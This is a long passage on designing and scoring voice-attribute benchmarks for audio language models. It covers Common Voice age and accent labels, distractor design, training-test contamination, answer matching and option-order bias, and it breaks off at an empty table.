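Speakers choose a decade, from "teens" to "nineties". Contributors to the forum thread *Age meta data* say that, as far as they know, the project has never collected exact ages, and one adds that exact ages could help someone identify a speaker. A benchmark can therefore combine these decades but not split them. AudioMarathon's youngest band, 18–30, cannot be built from these labels because "teens" includes people younger than 18 and "thirties" includes those aged 30.

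In English 25.0, 69% of the clips with an age label come from people in their teens, twenties or thirties. The oldest groups contribute far fewer.

| Age entry | Clips | Speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Teens and twenties | 790,969 | 14,730 |
| Thirties and forties | 597,540 | 7,979 |
| Fifties and sixties | 247,613 | 2,494 |
| Seventies and eighties | 19,949 | 420 |

These are the four bands that AIR-Bench uses, applied to a newer release. The speaker counts are upper limits because some speaker codes appear under more than one decade. The Pashto collection is even more lopsided. Jahani and colleagues found that speakers in their twenties and thirties account for 79% of its clips, and speakers aged sixty or over for less than 0.1%.

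A correct age entry can also go out of date. Suppose a speaker fills in the profile at a random point in a decade of life and never changes it. After one year, the speaker has a 10% chance of having moved into the next decade, and after three years a 30% chance. Mozilla's datasheet does not explain whether people are reminded to update the entry, or whether old clips keep the old decade when somebody does. The overlapping rows in the age table show that some codes have clips under different entries. This fits with the label changing between recordings, but the rows would look the same if people had merely started with a blank profile and filled it in later.

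Grouping decades reduces the number of outdated age labels. With bands of two decades, a speaker who started at a random point in the band and has not updated the profile for three years has a 15% chance of being in the wrong band. Speakers with outdated labels are always older than the label, so a model that judged every voice correctly would appear to overestimate age.

### Accent

Before 2022, contributors could only choose their accent from a list. Communities could propose additions to it through GitHub, according to Mozilla's *Languages and Common Voice*. In mid-2022, the project began letting contributors also describe their accent in their own words. Mozilla told them that where they had lived and which other languages they spoke could shape an accent, and invited them to share anything they felt was relevant.

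In *Common Voice and Accent Choice*, Reid and Williams (2023) studied 14,822 accent entries written by speakers, taken from the English 11.0 release, which came out soon after the change. They separated entries that held several accents and merged those that meant the same thing. "Midwestern United States", for instance, appeared in about ten forms. One speaker wrote "Indian with a tinge of an RP accent", which they split into a place, a named accent (Received Pronunciation, a prestigious accent of British English) and a description of the accent's strength.

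There were 164 distinct accent descriptions, 16 from Mozilla's list and 148 written by speakers. About two thirds named a place, including 42 countries, 44 regions within countries and 10 cities. In the rest, some speakers identified themselves as non-native or called their accent academic or educated, while others used terms such as "heavy consonants", "sultry" and "sassy".

Most of these descriptions come from very few people. "Midwestern United States" counts as frequent with 17 speakers, and many others have only one. The free-text field had therefore barely changed the distribution of labels by the time of the study, though the responses showed how poorly a list of countries fits the way people think about their speech. Reid and Williams note that the list probably influenced what people typed, since both were on the same page. Their speaker counts call for some caution, because their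 filtering left 861,134 supposedly unique speakers, several times the number in English 25.0. Reid's *Common Voice and accent choice*, the published version of the study, reports that the same types of description also worked for Kiswahili.

The main problem for benchmark makers is that Common Voice has no process for checking accents. A person may choose "England English" because they live in London, learned English from a British teacher or grew up in Leeds. The list also groups very different accents together. "India and South Asia" covers India, Pakistan and Sri Lanka, where dozens of first languages influence how people speak English. A model that correctly recognizes a Tamil speaker's accent has to choose the same label as for a Punjabi speaker.

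Accent categories entered as free text may overlap. One person can enter "England English", "Northern England" and "Northumbrian English" together, so if a question offers the first two as competing options, both are correct for that speaker. Olijslager and colleagues avoided this by sorting the text into five broad groups and leaving out the rest, which produced a list very similar to the old one.

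Rare accent labels also cover few speakers. In English 25.0, the label "Scottish English" covers 68,091 clips, nearly as many as "Australian English", but only 267 speakers compared with 941. The average Scottish speaker recorded 255 clips. Most of the clips in a thousand-clip Scottish test could easily come from a few dozen people, and a model that handles those voices well will seem to handle the accent well.

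### Profiles that do not match the voice

Even a complete profile may describe someone other than the speaker, or a person who does not exist. Because the website cannot verify who is reading, any volunteer could have uploaded a synthetic voice under a profile of their choice in 2022 or later.

A thread on the Common Voice forum, *Low Quality Russian Script Speech dataset. Synthesized voices*, suggests that some of the dataset's clips are synthetic. A volunteer, Libra, reviewed between 100 and 200 Russian clips and judged 40–50% of them to be synthetic. A project representative replied that such voices were not welcome and asked reviewers to reject them.

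That is one person's judgement about one language. The clips were still waiting for votes, so the share of synthetic voices among validated clips should be lower. But reviewers can only reject the synthetic voices they recognise, and good ones are hard to spot. A synthetic clip that passes review has a correct transcript, which is enough for the collection's main purpose, but its age label is either the uploader's age or made up.

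Recordings can also be mislabelled by accident when people share a device. Mozilla's *Contribute to Common Voice* suggests that organisers set up a conference booth with one or two devices and invite passers-by to record. It advises participants in group events to create accounts on their own devices, but its advice for booths does not mention separate accounts. If the organiser stays logged in, every visitor's recordings are labelled with the organiser's age, gender and accent. How often this happens is unknown.

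Such an error affects more clips when the speaker is a prolific contributor. Jahani and colleagues measured how unevenly speakers had contributed to the validated Pashto clips with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone records the same amount and close to 1 if one person records nearly everything. The coefficient was 0.941, the same as if about 6% of the speakers, some 390 people, had recorded all the clips in equal shares. One wrong entry by a speaker who recorded that much could mislabel thousands of clips.

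VoxCeleb, a collection of celebrity speech from YouTube videos, takes each speaker's gender and nationality from Wikipedia, so other people can check the labels and nobody can submit a false profile. But nationality is a poor substitute for accent. Reid and Williams list VoxCeleb among the collections that describe a speaker with a country, such as "USA", and an actor with an American passport may have grown up in Dublin. Audio language models may also recognise the celebrity and recall the facts instead of judging the voice.

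### What listeners could confirm

CREMA-D's ratings let benchmark makers compare a model's emotion score with a human one. Common Voice doesn't allow this for gender, age or accent, because its listeners vote only on the words. It is therefore hard to know whether a model that gets 55% on an age task is doing badly or as well as the recordings allow.

Human listeners would probably score only modestly on age. Olijslager and colleagues merged decades into three groups partly because listeners often cannot tell people in their thirties from people in their forties, though they do not say how large the error is. A forum contributor who was building a moderation tool for the project left age out, saying that people can distinguish only a child, a young adult and an elderly person, and added that even gender can sometimes be difficult.

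When age is scored in bands, a guess that misses the true age by *e* years stays in the correct band with probability 1 − *e*/*w*, where *w* is the width of the band in years. This assumes that *e* is smaller than *w* and that true ages are spread evenly over the band. A guess that is five years off therefore lands in the right decade half the time, and in the right 20-year band three quarters of the time.

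In practice, some guesses miss by more than others. The table assumes that the errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age.

| Average size of the error | Correct decade | Correct 20-year band |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9 years | 54% | 76% |
| 10 years | 30% | 53% |

The first row uses the measured error of a model rather than a human listener. Olijslager and colleagues cite earlier work in which a small model, trained to estimate age from a speech system's internal representation, was off by about 4.9 years on average. In the same line of work, a simple classifier identified gender with over 99.8% accuracy, and results for accent fell between those for age and gender. The second row is hypothetical and shows what a less precise listener would achieve. Even with the trained model's error, nearly half of its answers would fall in the wrong decade, so a test with ten-year bands would penalize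 a system that estimates age rather well.

Human accuracy at recognizing accents depends on which accents the listener knows. A Glaswegian will probably distinguish two Scottish accents that sound the same to a Texan. A human accuracy figure for an accent task therefore means little unless the test makers also report where the listeners came from.

### Cleaning the labels, and the price

The first step is to remove clips that reviewers have not validated and clips with blank fields. This removes most of the speakers and, as in Pashto, may change the mix of the remaining speakers. The next step is to find client IDs with conflicting entries and either drop them or keep only the clips with the most common entry. This removes little data in English, since the overlaps in the gender and age tables come to 2% to 3% of the speakers.

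Limiting the number of clips per speaker prevents a few people from dominating the test. For a master's thesis, Fredrik removed Common Voice 7.0 clips without metadata, set a 15-second limit and kept at most five clips per speaker. This left 221,211 clips from 43,255 speakers in 74 languages. A test needs far fewer clips, so a limit of one per speaker is practical for the common groups. The limit does not help when one person has several IDs, but people who record without logging in have no profile, so removing clips without metadata already excludes most of them.

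Balancing the groups removes many more clips, because the smallest group limits the size of the test. With one clip per speaker in English 25.0, the 420 speakers in their seventies and eighties limit a balanced four-band age test to 1,680 questions. Balancing gender within each band as well would leave at most 194 speakers per band and 776 questions in all, because about 97 of the oldest speakers are women if they divide by gender as the collection does. These counts include speakers whose clips failed validation, so the usable test may be smaller. An unbalanced test keeps more clips, but a model can score well on it by favouring the most common answer.

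Merging categories is another way to get larger groups. Three age groups and five accents are easier to fill than nine decades and 164 descriptions, and the labels are more likely to be right. But the questions become easier and less informative. A model that can tell a teenager from a pensioner may still be unable to tell a 35-year-old from a 55-year-old, and Olijslager and colleagues' three age groups would be useful for testing the first ability but may reveal little about the second.

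Training a classifier also requires training and test sets that share no speakers. Zuluaga-Gomez, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *CommonAccent*, found that the official test set had too few clips of some accents and none of others. They pooled the official sets, drew new ones with at most 100 test clips per accent, and reached 97.1% accuracy on 16 English accents. Their description of the procedure does not mention keeping speakers separate. If any speakers appeared in both sets, the classifier could have recognised their voices rather than their accents, which would inflate the score. A zero-shot benchmark has no training set, but its test speakers may still be in a model's training data if the developers used Common Voice.

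Reviewers' votes help to find clear recordings, and Nachesa and colleagues used them to pick the best 50 clips for each of three accents. But reviewers are more likely to approve speech they understand easily, which may favour mild accents over strong ones despite Mozilla's instructions. A test built from the highest-rated clips could therefore contain the speakers whose accents are hardest to identify.

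The most thorough option is to hire listeners to judge each clip and compare their answers with the speaker's profile. This would catch many shared accounts and wrong clicks, and it would provide the missing human score. But deleting every clip on which the listeners and the profile disagree would also remove women with low voices, seventy-year-olds who sound fifty and Scots who have lived abroad for decades. The remaining speakers would all sound the way listeners expect, so a model would score higher on them than on its actual users. It is better to keep the disputed clips, store both labels and report the score on those clips separately.

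## Turning labelled clips into multiple-choice questions

A benchmark builder turns a labelled clip into a test item by adding a question, a list of options and a record of the correct answer. These additions can affect the difficulty as much as the recording does. For example, a question about a voice labelled "fifties" is easy if the other options are "teens" and "twenties", but very hard if they are "forties" and "sixties".

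### How AIR-Bench makes an item

Yang and colleagues aimed for about a thousand questions on each of AIR-Bench's 19 tasks. The released files contain more than that for gender and emotion, according to *AIR-Bench-Foundation*, a guide to the EvalScope toolkit, which runs the benchmark.

| Task | Questions and source corpora | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 780 from Common Voice, 1,000 from MELD | 2 |
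| Age | 1,000 from Common Voice | 4 |
| Emotion | 1,000 from IEMOCAP, 1,000 from MELD | 4 |

More than half of the gender questions come from *Friends*, a series with six main characters. Those thousand clips probably contain far fewer voices than the 780 clips from Common Voice, and a model that recognises the actors could answer without judging gender from the voice.

For the woman in her fifties who reads the sentence about the museum, the builder converts her label into the band "fifties to sixties", then picks one of 50 phrasings of the age question, lists the four bands in random order and records the letter of the correct one. The labels go into the options with little editing. One option in the age item that EvalScope prints is "thirties to fourties", which keeps the misspelling "fourties" from Common Voice's data files.

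To get the 50 phrasings, the team gave GPT-4 a custom prompt and three sample questions, then people reviewed its output and chose the final set. The team wanted variety so that a model would have to follow instructions and could not rely on one template. If they spread the phrasings evenly, each covers 20 of the thousand age clips. One odd wording then has little effect on the total score, but it is also hard to spot, because a single answer moves the accuracy for that phrasing by five points. With one question per clip, it is also impossible to tell from the results whether a wrong answer came from a hard clip or a confusing question. Asking about every clip in several wordings would separate the two, but would make the test several times as long.

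Reviewers have to check that paraphrasing a question doesn't change its correct answer. For example, AIR-Bench includes the question "Which age range do you believe best matches the speaker's voice?" Paraphrasing it as "How old is the speaker?" would change the correct answer for a seventy-year-old who sounds fifty, because the question would then be about the speaker's actual age rather than how old they sound.

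For tasks with a fixed set of categories, the team drew the options at random from that set. This makes no difference for gender or age, where each question shows every category. It can matter for emotion, because MELD has seven emotions and a question has room for four. If the team drew from all seven, an angry clip could have any of 20 sets of wrong answers. Many listeners would find joy, neutral and sadness easier to rule out than disgust, fear and surprise. Comparisons between models remain fair because every model gets the same questions, but a low score on anger may partly reflect an unlucky draw of options.

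### An accent test built the same way

AIR-Bench has no accent task, so Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) built one in its style to test their model, TextPro-SLM, in *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side*. They sampled 1,000 clips from the English test split of Common Voice 22.0 and chose four answer options that they considered representative of major English accents and well supported in the collection.

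| Answer | Clips | Origin of the label |
|---|---|---|
| United States English | 310 | Mozilla's list |
| England English | 310 | Mozilla's list |
| India and South Asia (India, Pakistan, Sri Lanka) | 309 | Mozilla's list |
| Europe | 71 | 17 descriptions typed by speakers |

Common Voice has no accent called "Europe", so the team assembled it from 17 free-text descriptions. Five refer to German, including "Deutsch English" and "German native". Three refer to French and three to Dutch, including "native Dutch speaking". Russian, Polish, Slovak, Swedish, Icelandic and Finnish have one each.

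*Voxlect* (2025), a benchmark for dialect recognition, defines accent by pronunciation and prosody (intonation, rhythm and phrasing), and it is hard to name anything in either that these speakers share. Speakers of German, Dutch, Polish and Russian often pronounce a final "d" like a "t", so that "bad" sounds like "bat", but French speakers usually don't. Finnish puts the stress on the first syllable of a word, while French puts it near the end of a phrase. The closest thing to a shared trait is replacing the English "th" with another consonant, but Icelandic has its own "th" sounds.

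The speakers still have in common that they probably learned English as a second language and are not from South Asia. A model can find the class by elimination if it notices a foreign accent that does not sound Indian. That ability is useful, but it differs from recognising a European accent. The same model might well answer "Europe" for a Brazilian or Japanese speaker, and the benchmark has no such clips to test this.

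The four answers also overlap. England is in Europe, so a model that answers "Europe" for a London accent is correct but earns no point. Common Voice also lets people enter several accents, so a speaker's clips could fit more than one answer. A German who has long lived in Chicago, for example, might select "United States English" and also type "German". Cui and colleagues do not explain how they treated such clips.

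Rewording the option as "an accent from another European language" would remove the clash with England, though the class would still be as mixed. Another solution is to use a fourth accent from Mozilla's list. The whole English 25.0 release has 1,214 speakers under "Canadian English" and 941 under "Australian English". Australian would be the better choice, since many listeners cannot tell Canadians from Americans. But the test split may have been too small for this. Mozilla lists only 16,402 test clips in the release after the one Cui and colleagues used.

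### Class sizes and speakers

The 71 "Europe" clips account for 7.1 percentage points of the total score, so a model that never gave that answer could still reach 92.9%. A balanced test built from the same clips would have only 284 questions, 71 for each accent.

A builder who wants 250 clips per accent could look outside the official splits. Mozilla counts 1,881,067 validated clips in English 25.0, and the three splits contain 1,180,618 of them, which leaves about 700,000 in no split. But the speakers in those clips may also appear in the training split, so the clips lack the protection that an official test split offers when the tested model was trained on Common Voice.

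Yang and colleagues do not report how many of their age clips fall in each band. If the thousand clips followed the proportions of English 25.0, about 478 would come from speakers in their teens and twenties, 361 from those in their thirties and forties, 150 from those in their fifties and sixties, and 12 from those in their seventies and eighties. The real counts depend on the older release they used and its smaller splits. Benchmark builders should publish these counts, because a dozen clips are too few to show whether a model recognises elderly speakers.

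Neither team reports how many speakers its clips come from. Common Voice's test split probably limits how often speakers repeat, since contributors with few recordings tend to end up in it. Using only one clip per speaker would be safer, but client IDs do not match speakers exactly, since one person may have several. People may also share an ID, in which case its profile may not describe the person speaking.

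*Quantifying and Reducing Speaker Heterogeneity within the Common Voice Corpus* (Zhang, Farhadipour and colleagues, 2025) measured how often people share an ID in 76 languages, not including English. The researchers used a speaker-verification system, which turns each clip into a vector, to score how similar the final recording under each ID was to the other recordings under it. Five of them then listened to 2,280 pairs without seeing the scores. At a similarity of 0.354, they were equally likely to hear one speaker or two. On average, 3.5% of a language's clips fell below that threshold, but 21.8% did for Taiwanese Southern Min. Shared IDs therefore seem to affect a small minority of clips in most languages, and benchmark builders can use the same method to find them.

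### Age bands and their edges

Adjacent age bands put people of almost the same age into different classes, and according to *Speech-based Age and Gender Prediction with Transformers* (2023), age typically cannot be predicted to the year. A model that estimates a 49-year-old's age as 51 chooses AIR-Bench's "fifties to sixties" option and is marked wrong.

Age bands of different widths make some classes harder than others. FMSU-Bench, a 2026 benchmark in Chinese and English, has options such as "Teenager (13-18 years old)", which covers six years, and "Young Adult (19-35 years old)", which covers 17. By the same arithmetic as for Common Voice's decades, a guess that is five years off stays in the teenage band 17% of the time and in the young adult band 71% of the time. Teenage voices change quickly, so errors are probably smaller there, but the narrow band still leaves less room for them.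 Printing the ages in the options helps by making clear where each band begins and ends, which a label such as "middle-aged" leaves open.

Leaving gaps between the age bands avoids most edge errors. A builder using Common Voice could keep speakers in their twenties, forties and sixties and drop everyone else. The nearest speakers in two different classes would then be ten years apart, and a model whose estimate was less than five years off would always be closest to the right option. English 25.0 has 910 speakers in their sixties, the smallest of the three groups, so a balanced test with one clip per speaker could have up to 2,730 questions. However, the test would leave out speakers in their thirties and fifties, and a product may well have to make decisions about them. Scores would also be higher than on a test with bordering bands, so the two would not be comparable.

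### Similar and easy distractors

Wrong options that differ greatly from the correct answer test whether a model can detect an attribute at all, while similar ones test how finely it can distinguish that attribute, provided that the labels are equally fine. For tasks that had neither a fixed set of categories nor ready-made options, AIR-Bench used GPT-4 to write one correct and three wrong options, and prompted it to make the wrong ones resemble the correct one. This works when the correct answer is a matter of fact, but it is riskier for emotion, because some listeners may have heard the emotion named in a similar wrong option.

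*Towards Fine-Grained Multi-Dimensional Speech Understanding* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes FMSU-Bench, in which one kind of distractor differs from the right answer only in nuance, as with "sad with a hint of repentance" and "sad with a hint of disappointment". IEMOCAP evaluators often disagreed about much broader categories even while watching video of the scene, so listeners probably could not reliably tell these two apart from the sound. Before using such a pair, a benchmark builder could give the clip and both options to several new listeners. If they split evenly, a model can't be expected to find the right answer.

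FMSU-Bench's other kind of distractor fits the words but not the voice. For a speaker who says "I am so happy today" in a sorrowful tone, it would be "joyful and full of passion". A model that relies on the transcript will tend to choose it. Such a distractor only works if the question asks about the voice alone, but the benchmark's sample emotion question asks for a judgement based on "the vocal performance and textual context", so a model that gives the words some weight is following the instructions.

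Easy distractors suit a first test of a weak model or an attribute with coarse labels. A benchmark can also include both easy and hard distractors and report the scores separately. Separate scores would reveal when a model can tell angry from sad but not angry from disgusted, while a combined score could be as low as that of a model that guesses throughout.

### An "unclear" option

Most of these tests make the model choose a label even when listeners disagree about the clip. An "unclear" option would let the model report that the recording does not settle the matter, but the test would then need clips for which "unclear" is the correct answer. IEMOCAP could supply some, because its evaluators reached no majority on a quarter of the turns. Nobody judges the speaker's age or accent in Common Voice, so the builder would have to hire listeners to find unclear clips.

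How often listeners answer "not sure" is a poor guide to how unclear a recording is, and disagreement between them is a better one. When Zhang and colleagues judged whether two Common Voice clips came from the same speaker, they had agreed to use "not sure" sparingly and chose it for 2.4% of the pairs. But when all five judged the same 150 pairs, they did not all agree on any of them.

If "unclear" is never the right answer, a model trying to maximise its score will choose it only if it earns partial credit. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one 0 and "unclear" earns *c*. If the model's best guess has probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* on average, so "unclear" scores higher only when *p* is below *c*. With four ordinary options, *p* is always at least 0.25, so *c* must be larger than that. Setting *c* to 0.5 rewards a model for abstaining whenever it considers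 every answer less than 50% likely to be right. On a two-way gender question, *p* is never below 0.5, so abstaining for the same credit would never score higher on average than guessing.

However, partial credit changes what the score means. If *c* is 0.5, a model that always answers "unclear" scores 50% on a four-way emotion test, twice the chance level. Builders who include the option should therefore report how often each model chose it and how accurate the model was on the questions it answered.

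### Questions and labels written by a model

In AIR-Bench, people supplied the labels and GPT-4 wrote the questions, but for FMSU-Bench, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote both. Li and colleagues cut films and television shows into passages of five to six minutes, and Gemini described the context and setting of each passage. It then labelled each utterance for 14 properties, including the speaker's gender, age, accent and emotion. The team added clips from existing collections, including Common Voice, and processed them the same way.

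The team then kept a clip only if separate classifiers supported Gemini's labels for age, gender and accent, and a third-party emotion model agreed on whether the emotion was positive or negative. For the benchmark, two experts reviewed each remaining annotation. The team kept a clip if both accepted the annotation and dropped it if only one wanted a change. If both changed the annotation, a third expert decided whether their versions agreed. The English part has 911 questions on gender, 728 on age, 900 on accent and 815 on emotion.

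This process is much cheaper than collecting votes from scratch and allows far more detailed labels. But it favours typical voices, since a clip survives only if the classifiers and Gemini agree. The experts also started from a finished description, and someone who would have chosen "tired" independently may accept "sad" if Gemini has already written it. Benchmark makers could measure this effect by having some experts label a sample of clips without seeing Gemini's version. The choice of annotator also matters for the results, because three of the models the team tested belong to the Gemini series and may share its judgements about voices.

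Li and colleagues describe human checks of the annotations but no checks of the finished options. Options can give the answer away, for example when the right answer is "sad with a hint of disappointment" and a model writes distractors by changing one part at a time.

- Sad with a hint of disappointment
- Sad with a hint of repentance
- Angry with a hint of disappointment
- Joyful and full of passion

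The first option shares its main emotion with the second and its hint with the third, so someone who has never heard the clip could guess that the others were made from it and pick it. Any benchmark whose distractors are variations on the right answer runs this risk, though nothing in the published description shows that FMSU-Bench has the flaw. Single-word options reduce the risk. Testing a model on the questions without the audio would reveal the flaw.

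### Training on the test

Contamination occurs when a model has trained on the test clips, or on material so similar that its score no longer predicts how well it will do with new speakers. The TextPro-SLM study shows how easily this can happen. Cui and colleagues trained their model to recognise emotion on IEMOCAP and four other acted corpora. For age, they used the first quarter of the Common Voice clips that have an age label, a total of 319 hours. They then tested the model on AIR-Bench, which takes some of its emotion clips from IEMOCAP and all of its age clips from Common Voice.

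They don't describe removing AIR-Bench's clips from the training data. They list 12 hours of IEMOCAP, about the length of the entire corpus, so the model had probably trained on most or all of the thousand IEMOCAP clips in the test. Yang and colleagues tried to prevent such leaks by using only development and test subsets, as AIR-Bench's dataset card also states. But IEMOCAP has no official split. Researchers usually hold out one of its five recording sessions, so this precaution doesn't prevent a leak when a team trains on the whole corpus.

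The effect on the emotion score is unclear. The 7-billion-parameter version of TextPro-SLM scored 60.5%. If that figure weights IEMOCAP and MELD equally, a model that had memorised every IEMOCAP answer would have needed only 21% on MELD, which is below chance. Complete memorisation is therefore unlikely, but a partial advantage is possible. A separate MELD score would have been a cleaner measure, since MELD was not among the training corpora.

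The Common Voice overlap is harder to judge because the paper doesn't identify the release or split used for training. A quarter was 319 hours, so the total was about 1,280 hours. English 25.0 has roughly 2,400 hours of speech with age labels, assuming those clips are of average length, so the team probably used an older release or only part of a recent one. AIR-Bench took its clips from release 13.0. If the team trained on that release's training split, the two sets should share no client IDs. In *How to split data on the basis of speakers?*, a forum thread, agarwalaashish20 quotes the original Common Voice paper as saying that each speaker's recordings appear in only one split.

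That guarantee holds only within a release. In *Data distribution among sets*, a project reply to PKlumpp explains that the sets vary between releases so that no demographic skew persists. A speaker in the test split of release 13.0 may have kept recording and moved to the training split of release 22.0. The same problem led VB, in *[Average WER Calculation] Drop Common Voice WER*, to propose removing Common Voice from the average score of a speech recognition leaderboard. Other participants agreed, and one wanted to remove the Common Voice figures from the leaderboard altogether.

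The overlap between training and test data also depends on how a team selects its quarter of the clips. If Cui and colleagues had drawn a quarter of all age-labelled clips at random, including AIR-Bench's, about 250 of the thousand age questions would have used clips from the training data. Many more would have used other clips from speakers in the training data. A speaker with ten other clips in the collection would have had a 94% chance (1 − 0.75¹⁰) of at least one being used in training. Taking the first quarter of a file sorted by speaker would have kept most people's clips together, so far fewer speakers would have appeared in both training and test data.

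An age question is easier when the model heard the speaker in training, even if the clip is new, because the model may have learned to associate that voice with "fifties". This is less of a risk for the accent benchmark, because the training clips from Common Voice came with age labels and the accent labels came from another dataset. If a speaker appeared in both sets, the model would have learned the voice without its accent label.

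Li and colleagues used the same process to produce FMSU-Bench and the 2.3 million labelled clips on which they trained their own model, FM-Speech. They do not describe how they kept the two sets separate. Even if no clip appears in both, both may include clips of the same actor in the same film. They also trained FM-Speech on millions of multiple-choice questions made from the same kind of annotations, so it may have learned how a correct option is usually worded.

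A speaker-disjoint split, which puts all of a speaker's clips in either training or testing, prevents the most obvious leaks. For Common Voice, this means dividing the client IDs within one release. For CREMA-D, it means holding out actors, although the words will still repeat because every actor speaks the same twelve sentences. For IEMOCAP, holding out both actors in a session is better than holding out one, since they performed the same scenes together. MELD's main characters speak throughout the series, so keeping them out of training would lose much of the corpus.

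Dividing client IDs between the training and test sets can still put a person who has two IDs in both. A speaker-verification system could search for such people by comparing every test voice with every training voice, but so many comparisons would produce many false matches. The system that Zhang and colleagues used wrongly accepts 0.68% of pairs from different speakers on a difficult English test, at the setting where its two kinds of error are equally common. At that rate, comparing 1,000 test speakers with 10,000 training speakers would produce 68,000 false matches among ten million pairs, or 68 per test speaker. The true number would be lower because random pairs are easier to tell apart than those in the test, but a benchmark builder would still need a much stricter threshold and people to listen to the closest matches.

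None of this is possible when a developer keeps its training data secret, as most makers of leading models do. A builder can then use clips recorded after the model's release, such as those in the Common Voice updates that contain only new recordings. These clips cannot have been in the training data, but earlier recordings of the same speakers may have been. Recording people who have never published their voices avoids this problem too, as long as the builder keeps the recordings private.

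## Running the test: prompts, answer matching, refusals and option order

A program sends each question to the model and scores the reply. Two teams can report different scores for the same model, clips and questions if they prepare the audio, word the instructions or interpret the replies differently.

### From clip to mark

The test program first converts each recording to a format the model accepts. *SEA-SpeechBench* mixed stereo recordings down to mono, resampled them to 16,000 samples a second and scaled each clip to a common peak level. Scaling keeps quiet recordings usable, but it also removes differences in volume between clips. A shout and a murmur end up with the same peak, so the model loses one of the cues that separate anger from sadness. *SEA-SpeechBench* also limited its emotion, gender and age clips to 30 seconds, in line with most models' limits. Its shortest emotion clip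 lasts 0.12 seconds, barely a syllable, so a minimum length would make sense too.

The prompt contains the clip, the question, the options and an instruction on how to format the reply. The emotion prompt in *AHELM* ends with "Answer with only the emotion." Other teams ask for a letter, or for a letter and a short justification.

A model generates its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Temperature controls how random each choice of token is, and at 0 the model always picks the most probable one. *AHELM* uses a temperature of 0, a limit of 200 tokens and one try per question, while Yang and colleagues left each model on its default settings. A low token limit can lower the score of a model that reasons at length before answering, because its reply may be cut off before it gives the letter of its chosen option.

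A temperature of 0 doesn't guarantee the same reply every time. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a study of text models, cites an experiment in which a large open model produced 80 different completions in 1,000 runs at temperature 0. The variation came from the way the server grouped requests into batches. One-letter replies probably vary less than long ones, but a score difference of a few questions between two runs means little.

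Finally, the program works out which option the reply names and compares it with the label.

### Matching a reply to an option

The simplest way to match answers is to search each reply for an option letter. Yang and colleagues tried this on AIR-Bench, accepting "B", "B." and "B)", and measured how often it found a choice for each model. They then had GPT-4 do the matching.

| Model | Letter found by exact matching | Choice found by GPT-4 |
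|---|---|---|
| BLSP | 100.0% | 100% |
| NExT-GPT | 98.1% | 100% |
| SALMONN | 97.3% | 100% |
| Qwen-Audio Turbo | 48.2% | 100% |
| PandaGPT | 30.8% | 100% |
| Qwen-Audio-Chat | 30.7% | 100% |
| Macaw-LLM | 0.1% | 100% |
| SpeechGPT | 0.0% | 100% |

These percentages show how often a model gave a readable answer, not how often it was right. When GPT-4 matched the answers to the options, Qwen-Audio-Chat averaged 54.5% on the benchmark and BLSP 31.4%. With exact matching, Qwen-Audio-Chat could have scored no more than about 31%, so the two models would have looked equally good. Many of the unreadable replies were full sentences that meant the same as one of the options.

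To check the GPT-4 matcher, the team had three native English speakers choose the option closest to each of 400 replies from Qwen-Audio-Chat. GPT-4 agreed with them 98.2% of the time and the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo 96.4%. GPT-4's 1.8% disagreement rate can shift the score by at most 1.8 points, which is good enough for most purposes. However, the check covered only Qwen-Audio-Chat. SpeechGPT never gave a letter, and its replies may have been much harder to match. A matcher that always picks the closest option will also pick one when the reply doesn't answer the question, so a 100% matching success rate is not entirely reassuring.

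Emotion words are harder to match than letters because they have synonyms. *SEA-SpeechBench* used fixed word lists to read answers about gender and age, but a language model to judge answers about emotion. It compared three judges with native speakers on samples of 100 replies, using a correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. With English prompts, Gemma-3-27B and GPT-4.1 both reached 0.98, but Qwen3-Omni reached only 0.81. An unchecked judge could add more errors than it removes.

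The judge also needs rules for replies that don't exactly match the expected answer. *DEAF* (2026), a benchmark in which other cues conflict with the sound, instructs the judge to accept "cheerful" as a match for "happy" and "a young man" as an answer to either an age or a gender question. A reply such as "could be happy or sad" goes into a third category, neither right nor wrong. Without that rule, a lenient judge could mark a model correct for naming two options every time.

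### Comparing option probabilities

An evaluator can avoid answer matching by reading the probabilities that the model assigns to the options and taking the highest. This always gives an answer and shows how close the decision was. Yang and colleagues chose free generation instead because it is closer to how people use these models.

The two methods can disagree for the same model. Suppose that after the museum question a model gives 4% probability to "C", 3% to "A", 2% to "B", 1% to "D", and 90% to "I", the start of "I'm sorry, I can't determine that." Among the options, C is the most probable and is correct, but a user would get a refusal. Option probabilities are therefore better for finding out what the model can distinguish, and free generation is better for predicting its reply.

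The main obstacle is access to the probabilities. According to Didenko and colleagues, commercial services rarely expose them, so researchers can use this method on open models but seldom on the leading closed ones. Scoring open models by probabilities and closed models by their replies would favour the open ones, since only the closed models could lose points for refusals or unreadable answers.

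### The order of the options

Position bias is a tendency to choose an option because of its position in the list. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hearing the Order*, tested for it in six audio language models. They used four-option questions from two audio benchmarks (MMAU and MMAR) and one text benchmark (MMLU), and also made versions with the question and options read by a synthetic voice. They placed the right answer at A in every question and measured accuracy, then did the same for B, C and D, shuffling the other options each time.

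Every model's accuracy changed with the position of the right answer, by about 5 percentage points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and the two Qwen2.5-Omni models and by nearly 24 points for Phi-4-Multimodal, which often favoured A and avoided D. Voxtral-Mini avoided D on written questions but favoured it on spoken ones. None of the three benchmarks is limited to questions about the voice, so the effect may differ in size for emotion or age.

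Removing the option letters had no consistent effect on the bias and usually lowered accuracy, in one case from 70.8% to 60.8%. By contrast, Didenko and colleagues review findings that dropping the letters made some text models much less sensitive to order.

A benchmark with an uneven answer key can reward a model's bias toward certain option positions. In the MMAU questions that Lin and colleagues used, the right answer was A 38.3% of the time and D only 12.6%, so a model that always chose A would score well above the 25% expected from guessing. The risk is greater when the options always appear in the same order. If "male" is always A and "female" always B, a preference for A looks the same as a tendency to hear voices as male. Always listing age bands from youngest to oldest creates the same problem.

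Shuffling each question's options once, as Yang and colleagues did, prevents this kind of confusion without extra queries. A model with a strong position bias still loses points, though, and the score depends slightly on the shuffle. Asking each question in several orders reduces both problems. In cyclic permutation, the options rotate until each has occupied every position once.

For example, a model given an angry clip might narrow the answer to two emotions and pick whichever is listed first. The table shows its answers when the two emotions are angry and sad, and when they are angry and happy.

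| Order of the options | Torn between angry and sad | Torn between angry and happy |
|---|---|---|
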